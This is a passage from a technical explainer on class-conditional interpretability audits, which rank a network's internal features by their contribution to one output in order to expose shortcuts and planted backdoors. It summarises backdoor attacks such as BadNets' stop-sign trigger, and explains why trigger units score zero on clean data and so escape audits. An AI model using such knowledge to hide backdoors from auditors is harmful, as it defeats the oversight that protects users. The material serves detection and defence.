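# Class-conditional auditing: finding the internal features that drive a specific output

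## What the audit asks and the terms it uses

A class-conditional audit checks whether a neural network produces a particular output for a bad reason. The auditor picks an output, such as the label "hummingbird" or a harmful reply from a chatbot, ranks the network's internal features by how much each one pushed towards it, and examines only the highest-ranked features.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports a real case in which image classifiers labelled photographs of a bird feeder with no bird as "hummingbird". The classifiers had been trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in which hummingbird feeders appear only in the hummingbird pictures. Accuracy scores did not reveal the problem because the test photographs come from the same collection.

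### From picture to label

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, the red, green and blue values of its pixels, and passes them through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The final layer combines the activations from the layer before into one raw score per class, called a logit. A last function turns the logits into probabilities, and the predicted label is the class with the highest one. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the given labels on a large set of examples. Each example is labelled with the right class, but not with the part of the picture that justifies it.

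Image networks usually run the same detector at every position in the picture, and the neurons that share a detector form a channel. Some channels respond to things people have words for, while others respond to patterns with no ready name. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article about the classifier GoogLeNet, shows channels for "dog snout", "fur" and "floppy ear", including several floppy-ear channels that differ in how droopy the ear is.

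A feature is any unit inside the network with measurable activity. It may be a neuron, a channel, a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted mix of many neurons), or a latent from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second model trained to rewrite activations as a few active items, called latents, from a large dictionary. Much of the literature also uses "feature" for things in the picture, such as the feeder, but "cue" is a clearer word for those.

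Activation measures how strongly a feature responds to an input. Contribution, or attribution, estimates how much that response raised or lowered one chosen output. The two can differ. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a grass detector may be very active but have no effect on the logit for "labrador", or even lower it. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured both in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, over 50,000 ImageNet pictures. At every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, so only a small subset of channels mattered for any one decision. An audit that examines only the top-ranked features relies on this concentration.

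### Shortcuts and backdoors

A shortcut is a cue that accompanies a class in the training data without being part of the class, and that the model uses as evidence for the class. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard definition of a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on ordinary benchmarks but fails when conditions change. One of its examples is a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

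They also built a toy case that shows why ordinary testing misses this. A small network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes moved, its accuracy dropped to chance because it had learned positions. Either shape or position is enough to solve the original test, so an auditor can't tell from the score which one the network uses.

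Some shortcuts do little damage. A classifier can gain a little confidence from grass when it identifies a cow, much as people recognise a cow more readily in a field. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore call a shortcut "harmful" only if it triggers the prediction by itself, with the true object absent, as the feeder does. A harmful shortcut can also override a class that is in the picture. Water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and classifiers label many fountains "fireboat".

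Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of sorting birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Water in the background is a spurious cue if the classifier is supposed to sort by the bird's body, but a relevant one if it is supposed to sort by habitat. Nobody can tell from the network's weights which was intended, so someone who knows the task has to judge.

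A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model. When the input contains a certain pattern, the trigger, the model gives an output the attacker chose, the target class. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a detector of US traffic signs by adding pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square to the training data and labelling them as speed-limit signs. The trained network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, and it classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. It also classified a photograph of a real stop sign, on which the researchers had stuck a Post-it note, as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

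To the training algorithm, the yellow square and the bird feeder are both cues that predict a label. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes poisoned training as teaching a shortcut from trigger to target label, whatever else the input contains. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no method can separate a trigger from a natural cue without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels correct, and the resulting classifier leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. The poisoned pictures were odd but plausible, so it is hard to say why a detector should flag them. They also point out that a tennis ball already works as a trigger in classifiers nobody has tampered with.

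Such "natural backdoors" also occur outside vision. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched normally trained code models for strings that would flip their predictions to a chosen label. They found that these natural triggers were prevalent across 44 combinations of model, task and target, and traced them in part to biases in the training data. The natural triggers were weaker than planted ones. A strong trigger is therefore some evidence of an attacker, though a strong natural shortcut would look the same.

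An auditor's ordinary data usually contains examples of a shortcut, because the model learned the shortcut from similar data. Anyone with a folder of hummingbird photographs, for instance, has pictures of feeders. The same data usually doesn't contain a trigger, and Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that any interpretability method that works from a dataset can reveal a trojan only if the dataset already contains the trigger. In the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. On clean pictures those neurons contribute almost nothing to any logit, so they never reach the top of the ranking.

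The distinction is somewhat blurry. An attacker can choose an everyday object as the trigger, as Casper and colleagues did with forks, and an auditor who has the poisoned training set can find the trigger somewhere in it. The cases also differ in intent, since an attacker who knows which defence to expect can design around it, while nobody chose the bird feeder to avoid detection.

### What choosing an output adds

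The most familiar way to explain a classifier's decision is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels of one image that mattered most. The map shows where the relevant pixels are, but not what the network detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network that estimates age from faces. For three people of very different ages, the map highlights the same region, around the eyes. Ranking the internal features by their relevance to each prediction shows that the network used large irises and round eyes for the small child, and heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs for the person over 60.

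Pixel scores are also hard to average across images, since the same pixel shows a beak in one photograph and sky in the next. Internal features keep the same meaning from input to input, so their scores can be averaged. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) average scores over many prompts to a language model, which reduces the noise from any single prompt.

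Another practice is to catalogue everything a model has learned. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a tool that represents each neuron as a vector in a searchable database, so that a user can look up whether the model encodes a given concept. A network that recognises bird feeders may use the information correctly, or hardly at all, so a catalogue entry for "bird feeder" doesn't by itself show a fault. To know whether it matters for "hummingbird", someone has to connect the entry to that output. SemanticLens also provides for links between neurons and predictions, but a class-conditional audit starts with those links.

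The immediate benefit of a class-conditional audit is a shorter list of features to inspect. The classifier in the hummingbird study has 2,048 neurons in the layer of interest, and Neuhaus and colleagues showed their human judge ten components per class. Dupre la Tour and Mossing kept 100 latents from a dictionary that typically holds about two million. Without such a cut, the work soon becomes impractical. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates that it would take hours to understand the many channels that slightly affect a single image's classification.

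Fixing the output also lets the judge assess whether a feature is a fault, because the answer depends on the output. A water-jet detector is unremarkable for "fountain" but deserves a closer look for "fireboat".

All of this assumes that the auditor has picked the right output. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, advise practitioners to compute attributions for the class tied to the suspected cue. That class is easy to get wrong in the traffic-sign example. The attack concerns stop signs, but the backdoor drives the output "speed limit", so "stop sign" is the wrong output to audit. Sometimes the auditor should compute contributions for a counterfactual class, meaning a class other than the one the model predicted.

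When the list of classes is fixed, the auditor can go through them all, as the hummingbird study did for ImageNet's 1,000. Backdoor scanners that use trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that forces a suspected output, also try each label in turn. A language model that writes free text has no such list, so the auditor can condition only on behaviours that someone has already seen or worried about.

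### The steps

The procedure has the same outline for a picture classifier and a chatbot:

1. **Choose the output.** This is a class label, or a behaviour described precisely enough to recognise when it occurs.
2. **Score the features.** For a set of inputs, estimate how much each feature raised or lowered that output.
3. **Keep and display a few.** Take the highest-scoring features and show what each one responds to, for example with the training pictures that activate it most.
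4. **Judge them.** A person, or increasingly another model, decides whether each feature is a proper part of the class, a shortcut or something stranger.
5. **Test them causally.** Change the feature and see whether the output follows. Ablation removes a feature's activity or replaces it with its average. Steering adds the feature's direction to the activations, or subtracts it.

The last step is needed because fast scoring methods are approximate. They typically use the slope of the output at a feature's current activation to estimate the effect of removing that feature, and this estimate can be inaccurate when the change is large. Judgement is also limited, because even a convincing set of example pictures shows what activates a feature without showing what the feature does.

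### What "reliable" means here

An audit can miss a real problem, flag one that does not exist, or find a real problem and misidentify it. To measure such failures, Adebayo and colleagues trained some models to depend on a planted cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, and others not to. One measure compares the two groups' explanations on inputs without the cue. If they look alike, an auditor who does not already know what to look for has no sign of the problem. A second, for false alarms, checks whether a sound model's explanations on inputs with the cue resemble those of a model that depends on it. A third checks whether a faulty model's explanation highlights the cue, which is the closest of the three to naming the problem correctly.

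Naming a component wrongly matters because people act on the name. The component behind the feeder result also responds to red flowers, so an engineer who knew it only as "bird feeder" and removed feeders from the training data might leave much of the fault in place. A similar problem arises with backdoors. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports that several different patterns can push a network's activations in the same direction as the original trigger, and that training a model to ignore the known trigger may leave the others working.

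Missed shortcuts are the hardest failure to measure. An auditor can check a flagged shortcut by testing the model on pictures that show the cue without the object, but nobody knows how many shortcuts an ordinary model contains. Much of the evidence on these audits therefore comes from models in which researchers planted the fault themselves.

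## Scoring each feature's contribution to one output

At the last layer of a classifier, a logit splits into contributions exactly. Every feature in the layer before has one weight per class. The network multiplies each feature's activation by its weight for the class, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias:

logit(class) = bias(class) + sum over features of [weight(class, feature) × activation(feature)]

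Each product is that feature's contribution. Setting the feature to zero changes the logit by exactly that amount.

These numbers are for one image. To rank features for a whole class, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, averaged each feature's activation over the training images that their network predicted as the class, multiplied each average by the class's weight for that feature, and kept the five features with the largest products out of 2,048. Because the weights are the same for every image, this is equivalent to averaging the products. Neuhaus and colleagues started from the same products in the hummingbird study, but regrouped them with a class-wise principal component analysis before ranking.

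Singla and Feizi deliberately left the model's mistakes out of the score. An earlier method, which Singla had worked on, picked the features whose activity best predicted whether the model would misclassify an image. That method misses shortcuts that work well. If feeders lead the model to the right answer on every hummingbird picture in the training set, the feeder feature's activity doesn't predict errors, so the method doesn't pick it.

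### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They describe four features of a bird classifier, with activations averaged over the images it predicts as "hummingbird". The margin is the hummingbird logit minus the bee logit, ignoring biases.

| Feature | Mean activation | Weight to "hummingbird" | Weight to "bee" | Contribution to "hummingbird" | Contribution to "bee" | Contribution to margin |
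|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Feeder | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| Foliage | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Trigger unit | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 4.2 | 2.25 | 1.95 |

Foliage ranks first by activation alone, although it hardly affects the logit. The trigger unit ranks first by weight alone, although it was inactive on all of these images. Wings contribute most to the hummingbird logit, at 2.4, and the feeder contributes most to the margin, at 1.35.

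The margin matters because the final probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Foliage adds 0.3 to both logits, so it does nothing to separate the two classes. The ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the margin, so with these activations the model rates "hummingbird" about 7 times as likely as "bee". Without the wings the ratio would be 3.9 to 1, and without the feeder it would be 1.8 to 1. Wings add more to the hummingbird logit than the feeder does, but they add most of that amount to the bee logit too.

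A margin ranking depends on the rival class. If the rival were "teapot", which presumably puts little weight on wings, the wings would return to the top of the ranking. The auditor therefore has to choose the rival, for instance the runner-up on each image or the classes the model most often confuses with the target.

Contributions also depend on the chosen baseline. The table measures them against zero activity, so a feature gets credit even for activity it shows on every picture. Suppose the wings feature averages 1.0 over the whole dataset and the feeder feature averages 0.1. Measured from those averages, wings contribute 1.2 × (2.0 − 1.0) = 1.2 to the hummingbird logit and the feeder contributes 1.0 × (1.5 − 0.1) = 1.4. The feeder now contributes more than the wings, even without a comparison to a rival class.

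None of these choices helps find the trigger unit on clean images, because its activation is 0 and its contribution is therefore 4.0 × 0 = 0. If a trigger drove the activation to 3.0, the unit would add 12 to a logit whose other terms sum to 4.2, enough to outweigh almost anything else in the image.

### Estimating contributions in deeper layers

Features in earlier layers affect the logit through several more layers, so no single weight connects them to it. The direct way to measure a feature's contribution is to set it to its average over many inputs (mean ablation) and record how far the output falls. This takes one run per feature, which is too slow for a large dictionary.

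The usual shortcut is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the output as a straight line near the current activation. Write *M(a)* for the output when the feature's activation is *a*, with the other features in its layer held fixed, and *ā* for the average. The quantity of interest is

contribution = M(a) − M(ā)

The gradient, *M′(a)*, is the slope of the output at the current activation. Following that slope from *a* to *ā* gives

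M(ā) ≈ M(a) + M′(a) × (ā − a)

and substituting this into the first line gives

contribution ≈ M′(a) × (a − ā)

The estimate of a feature's contribution is the gradient of the output with respect to the feature's activation, multiplied by the activation's difference from its average. One backward pass, the same computation used in training, gives the gradients for all features at once. At the last layer, the gradient is the feature's weight on the output, and the estimate is exact.

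Dupre la Tour and Mossing use this formula to score sparse-autoencoder latents in language models. Each latent has a direction in activation space, and they measure how far the activations extend along it at each prompt token (a word or part of a word). As the output, they use the log-loss of a whole completion, which rises as the completion becomes less likely. A latent scores highly if, by the estimate, replacing its activity with the average would make the completion less likely. They average the scores over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the score for a second completion of the same prompt that lacks the behaviour. This difference is the language-model counterpart of the margin.

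### Where the straight line fails

The estimate is good only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the activation and its average. In the hummingbird example, suppose an auditor scores the probability of "hummingbird" instead of its logit, with "bee" as the only other class. Removing the feeder cuts the margin from 1.95 to 0.6 and the probability from 87.5% to 64.6%, so the feeder's true contribution is 23 percentage points. The first-order estimate is only 15 points, because the gradient is small where the probability curve flattens near 100%. This is one reason to score logits or margins instead of probabilities.

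Networks also contain flat regions internally, and scoring the logit does not remove them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input *x* that outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the estimate gives *x* no credit, even though setting *x* to 0 would lower the output to 0. A feeder detector that fires well beyond the level the next layer needs would drop out of the ranking for the same reason.

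Their remedy is integrated gradients. The method takes the gradient at many points on a straight line from a baseline to the actual value, instead of only at the end:

contribution = (value − baseline) × average gradient along the line

In the one-input case, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is ½ and the contribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is correct. Averaging the gradient at just two points on the path gives 23 percentage points for the feeder's effect on the probability. Sundararajan and colleagues developed the method for inputs such as pixels, with a black image as the baseline, and estimate that it needs between 20 and 300 calls to the network. The method works equally well on hidden features.

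When all the features move from their baselines together, their contributions add up to the total change in the output, a property called completeness. If the auditor moves one feature at a time instead, the result approaches that feature's true ablation effect. The two versions can give different scores. Suppose a neuron adds the wings and feeder signals but its output cannot exceed 1, and each signal is at 1. Removing either signal alone changes nothing, so ablating one at a time scores both at 0. Integrated gradients with both moving together scores each at 0.5. The second result is more useful to an auditor here, because the feeder is a harmful shortcut and should stay in the ranking.

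Methods that satisfy completeness can still divide the credit among inputs differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients credits the first input with the whole output because that input limits the result. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each input half. The researchers call it somewhat subjective to prefer one answer over the other.

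### Sharing out the output layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the chosen output backwards through the network, without using a path of intermediate points. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) call the quantity passed back "relevance" in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed when the network processed the image, measured as activation times weight. A neuron in an earlier layer adds up the relevance it receives from the neurons it feeds.

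With the table's numbers, the rule divides the hummingbird logit of 4.2 into 2.4 for wings, 1.5 for the feeder and 0.3 for foliage, the same as the exact split. It then divides the feeder neuron's 1.5 among that neuron's inputs. If a detector for red plastic supplied two-thirds of the input and a detector for glass tubes the rest, they receive 1.0 and 0.5. An input whose contribution is opposite in sign to the neuron's summed input receives relevance opposite in sign to the neuron's. Total relevance stays constant from layer to layer, apart from whatever the rule assigns to biases. A neuron on the plateau of an S-shaped function still passes back all its relevance, because the division does not use the slope.

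A drawback of LRP is that it is a family of rules. Bach and colleagues define it by constraints that many ways of dividing the output satisfy, and they show that one of these is misleading. It conserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so nothing counts as evidence against the class. The proportional rule also needs a fix for sums that come to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that compute the same function can receive different LRP scores if they are wired differently. This objection is serious for pixels but weaker for hidden features, since an auditor wants to know about the wiring. Even for hidden features, though, irrelevant details in the later layers can change the ranking.

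The auditor makes the scores class-conditional by starting with the relevance of one class and stopping at the layer of interest. Achtibat and colleagues did this for a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the head, with its black eye and red stripe, but the most relevant hidden channel was one for dotted texture, which they located on the bird's torso. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies the same procedure to a network that takes DNA as input and has one output per cell type. Starting from a cell type's output shows which DNA bases contribute to that output through a given hidden unit, while starting from the unit's own activation shows what the unit detects, regardless of how the network uses it.

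### How large the errors are in language models

Researchers have measured the errors of these estimates by comparing them with real interventions. The standard intervention is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from a different prompt rather than with the average. Attribution patching is the first-order estimate of this effect and uses the formula above, with the other prompt's activation in place of *ā*.

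In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested the gradient-based estimate of patching on sentences such as "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a drink to", which the model should complete with A. They measured the margin between the two names over 100 pairs of prompts. For the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large (OpenAI, 2019), the estimate's correlation with real patching was 0.006, so it was almost uninformative. Replacing the gradient with a coefficient from LRP raised the correlation to 0.956 and still took only two forward passes and one backward pass. The gains were smaller for attention layers, which move information between tokens, and the method requires choosing suitable LRP rules for each architecture.

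Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the full range of true effects. They also tested a correction that adds the next term of the Taylor expansion, which is half the curvature times the square of the change. In the hummingbird example, that term raises the estimate of the feeder's effect on the probability from 15 to 22 percentage points, and the true effect is 23. The correction can be applied in one step or in five smaller ones.

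| Model and task | First-order estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing with the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, picking a larger number | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling a fact | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well on the first two tasks but barely helps with factual recall, where the researchers replaced a word in the prompt with a random one. They traced most of the error to curvature in the part of the network after the component. The curvature of the component's own activation function had almost no correlation with the error, and correcting for that curvature alone produced errors above 750%.

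For an audit, ranking the right features near the top matters more than scoring them accurately. The plain estimate does better by that standard, but it still makes serious mistakes. On the name task in GPT-2, it recovered 95% of the 20 most important attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer). One head it underrated ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the estimate, so an auditor who inspected only the estimate's top 20 would have missed it.

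Zhang and Wang propose dividing the size of the curvature term by the first-order estimate and treating a ratio above 0.3 as a warning that the estimate may be inaccurate. For the feeder's effect on the probability, the ratio is about 0.5. In Pythia-410M, a small research model, the threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components were off by that much. This is tolerable if the next step is just a more careful calculation. Integrated gradients is the obvious alternative, but running it separately for each attention head takes about 25 GPU-days per task on models of eight billion parameters or more.

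These tests used models of up to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and mostly examined attention heads and neurons. Computing sparse-autoencoder latents adds another non-linearity, and Zhang and Wang leave measuring its effect to future work. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the plain estimate and then check the selected latents by steering. This catches latents whose estimated scores are too high, but not latents left out because their scores were too low.

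### What could drive an output and what did

A feature's gradient measures how much the output would change if the feature became slightly more active, whether or not it is active now. Its contribution also depends on how active it is. In the table, the trigger unit could drive the output, since it has the largest gradient, 4.0, but its contribution is zero because it was inactive.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using gradients to find latents that can steer a model towards a completion, and contributions to find latents that caused one. To find causes, they advise using completions that the model itself produced. If a person or another model wrote the text, the scores still show which latents made it more likely under the model being studied, but those latents did not cause the text.

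Ranking by gradient puts the backdoor's trigger unit first, but the list would also contain every other strongly connected feature that happens to be silent. The ranking can't distinguish a planted feature from a detector for some rare and harmless cue. In deeper layers, the trigger unit's gradient at a clean input can also be zero if the neurons it feeds are switched off. Changing the class doesn't help by itself, because the "bee" column already shows contributions for a counterfactual class and the trigger unit scores zero there too.

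TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), one of the best-known class-specific tests, also uses gradients. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) designed it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* for concepts that a person chooses, such as "striped". The user collects pictures of the concept, about 30 in some of the paper's experiments, and random pictures for comparison. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector, *v*, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept.

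Concept sensitivity is the directional derivative of the class logit along *v*, meaning the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move a small step in that direction:

sensitivity = gradient of the class logit at this layer · v

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this sum is positive. Even random pictures produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. To separate related concepts, such as stripes and dots, the user can train the classifier on one against the other, which gives a relative vector. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers and found that red mattered for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra", as one would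 expect. They also found that Siberian huskies mattered for "dogsled", which is closer to a shortcut.

The score counts only the sign of the sensitivity. At the last layer of the worked example, the gradient is the same for every image, so "feeder" and "foliage" would both get a perfect score of 1, although the feeder's weight is ten times larger. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) keeps the size by averaging the sensitivity over all inputs predicted as the class, then compares the result with that for random images. This separates the feeder from foliage but still puts the trigger unit above both, because sensitivity is a gradient and does not measure whether the concept appears in the images. To get a contribution, the auditor would multiply the sensitivity by how far each image's activations lie from the average along *v*. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use this formula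 with a latent's direction in place of the concept's.

### Whether the scores really depend on the class

Conditioning on a class is useful only if the explanation changes with the class. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested this for five saliency methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM. All five build a heatmap from a weighted sum of the activation maps of a layer's channels. The researchers sampled 1,000 validation images for each combination of network and dataset and kept those that the network classified correctly. For each image, they compared the top 5% of pixels in the heatmaps for the network's first- and second-ranked classes. They tested whether the median overlap was below 50%, which they describe as a lenient standard.

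On ImageNet, four of the five methods failed with ResNet-50, four with VGG-19, and two with ConvNeXt. All five passed with DenseNet-201, but no method passed with all four networks. The DenseNet-201 result depended on the layer. Its final convolutional layer has fewer than 20 active channels per class on average. When the researchers switched to a later layer in which nearly all channels are active, four of the five methods failed.

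Some overlap is legitimate, because if a photograph contains one small animal, the evidence for "hummingbird" and for "bee" will be in much the same place. But if the map looks the same for both classes, the auditor has no reason to think that it explains the choice between them. An auditor who sees the feeder highlighted for "hummingbird" might conclude that it drives that label in particular, when the method would have highlighted it for any label.

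The test concerned maps of the input, so it does not show that rankings of internal features have the same fault, but they could. In the worked example, wings rank first for both "hummingbird" and "bee". An auditor can run a similar check by comparing the top features in the two lists. A large overlap is a reason to rank by margin instead.

Williamson and colleagues' method, also called CASE, is another way to remove shared evidence. It averages the gradients of the three classes that the model most often confuses with the target, then removes the component of the target's gradient that lies along that average. It passed the overlap test on all four networks. With the table's weights and "bee" as the only rival, the same subtraction leaves the feeder with a contribution of about 1.29 and the wings with −0.18. This isolates the shortcut but gives the false impression that wings count against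 "hummingbird".

A model also doesn't always depend most on the evidence that separates two classes. When the researchers masked each method's top 5% of pixels, CASE did about as well as the other methods on most networks. On VGG-19, however, masking CASE's pixels cut the model's confidence by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for both LayerCAM and Score-CAM.

The closest evidence for hidden features is a 2026 study of ResNet-50 by Melander and colleagues, which compared contributions with activations. They scored each channel's contribution using integrated gradients with ten steps, then trained one sparse autoencoder on the contributions and another on the activations to find groups of channels that act together. Groups found from contributions correlated more strongly with ImageNet classes than groups found from activations, particularly in the middle layers, although the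 autoencoder was trained without class labels.

Those groups were also more useful for choosing which channels to remove. For the class "black widow", removing about 2% of the channels, picked from the two groups most correlated with the class, sharply reduced accuracy on that class and left the others largely unaffected. Across the 1,000 classes, the researchers needed to remove fewer channels to disable a class when they chose them by contribution rather than by activation. Choosing by contribution also worked better in a vision transformer, a network built on attention, but removal was less effective there overall.

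The study used each image's top logit, whatever its class, and looked for links to classes afterwards. An audit would fix the logit in advance, so the result supports using contributions rather than activations but doesn't directly test a class-conditional ranking. In early layers, channels that strongly raised the output at some positions in the image tended to strongly lower it at others, so the two effects largely cancel when a channel's contributions are summed over all positions. An auditor who ranks early channels by net contribution can therefore miss some that matter a great deal. Ranking positive and negative contributions separately avoids this problem.

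## Which features to score, how many to keep and how to show them

The contribution formulas work for any measurable unit inside a network, so the auditor has to choose which units to score. A ranking can reveal a shortcut only if one of the ranked units corresponds to it.

### Neurons and statistical directions

Neurons need no extra training, and together they contain everything that a layer passes on. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023) found that one neuron in the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier, responded to long diagonal lines, round holes and animal faces. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction spread over many of them. If this neuron scores highest for a class, the auditor still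 doesn't know which of the three patterns mattered.

In a language model, an auditor can score either the hidden neurons of a feed-forward block or the block's outputs, and the choice affects how many units an explanation needs. The block computes a wide hidden layer, applies a non-linear function to each hidden neuron, and mixes the results into a narrower output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two options on a task in which Llama-3.1-8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. An explanation built from hidden neurons needed about 100 times fewer units than one built from outputs. With LRP-based scores, about 200 hidden neurons accounted for almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, which is as compact as an explanation built from sparse-autoencoder latents. Neurons are therefore a serious option for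 an audit, although the task was simple and a compact list can still contain neurons with several meanings.

Statistical methods can also find directions that combine neurons. Principal component analysis, which Neuhaus and colleagues applied class by class, finds the directions along which the data vary most. These directions are perpendicular to each other, so there can't be more of them than neurons, and one component can still mix several features. TCAV uses labelled examples to find a direction for one named concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend such supervised methods when the concept is known in advance, and sparse autoencoders for open-ended exploration. An auditor looking for a shortcut that nobody has named is exploring in this way, so the recommendation favours sparse autoencoders.

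### Sparse-autoencoder latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a layer's activations, *x*, into a longer list of latent activations, *z*, and the decoder uses *z* to rebuild *x*:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices *W* and the constants *b* are learned, and *f* sets most entries of *z* to zero. Each column of *W_dec* is one latent's direction, so the reconstruction *x̂* is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant. In the standard version, training minimises

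‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the latent activations)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity. *λ* sets the balance between them. The penalty also shrinks activations that should be large. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping only the *k* largest activations, or by learning a threshold for each latent.

The reconstruction is never perfect, and the remainder is an error term, *e* = *x* − *x̂*. Multiplying every part by the gradient of the output, *g*, shows what this means for an audit:

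g · x = sum over latents of [z_j × (g · d_j)] + g · b_dec + g · e

Here *d_j* is the direction of latent *j*. The last term is the error's first-order contribution, which belongs to no latent. If the dictionary has no direction for bird feeders, the feeder's contribution may end up in this term, and no feeder latent will appear in the ranking. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows the common practice of adding the error back when running the model, which keeps the outputs unchanged but leaves the error unexplained. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) hypothesizes that much of the error is "dark matter", features with a simple linear structure that the autoencoder did not learn. Arora and colleagues rank the error term alongside the latents, so an auditor can at least see when it is large.

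A common measure of what the reconstruction costs the model is "loss recovered", which *SAEBench* (2025) defines as

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

*H_orig* is the model's normal next-token error, *H\** is the error when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and *H₀* is the error when zeros replace them. If these errors are 2.0, 2.1 and 12.0, the score is 99%. The score averages over ordinary text, so a dictionary can score well and still lack a direction that matters for one rare behaviour.

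Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right latents either. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a toy model with known features. When the autoencoder was limited to fewer latents at a time than the number of active features, a version that mixed features together reconstructed the data better than one that represented them correctly.

Barez and colleagues describe other faults that affect a ranking. In absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific one fires instead. A latent for "starts with S", for example, may not fire on "short" if the dictionary has a separate latent for that word. In splitting, a larger dictionary divides one latent into several narrower ones. Retraining the autoencoder with a different random seed also changes the latents, and often fewer than half remain the same.

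### Cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder reads the input of a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output through a sparse set of latents. A cross-layer transcoder lets each latent write to its own layer and all later ones, so the predicted output of layer *m* is

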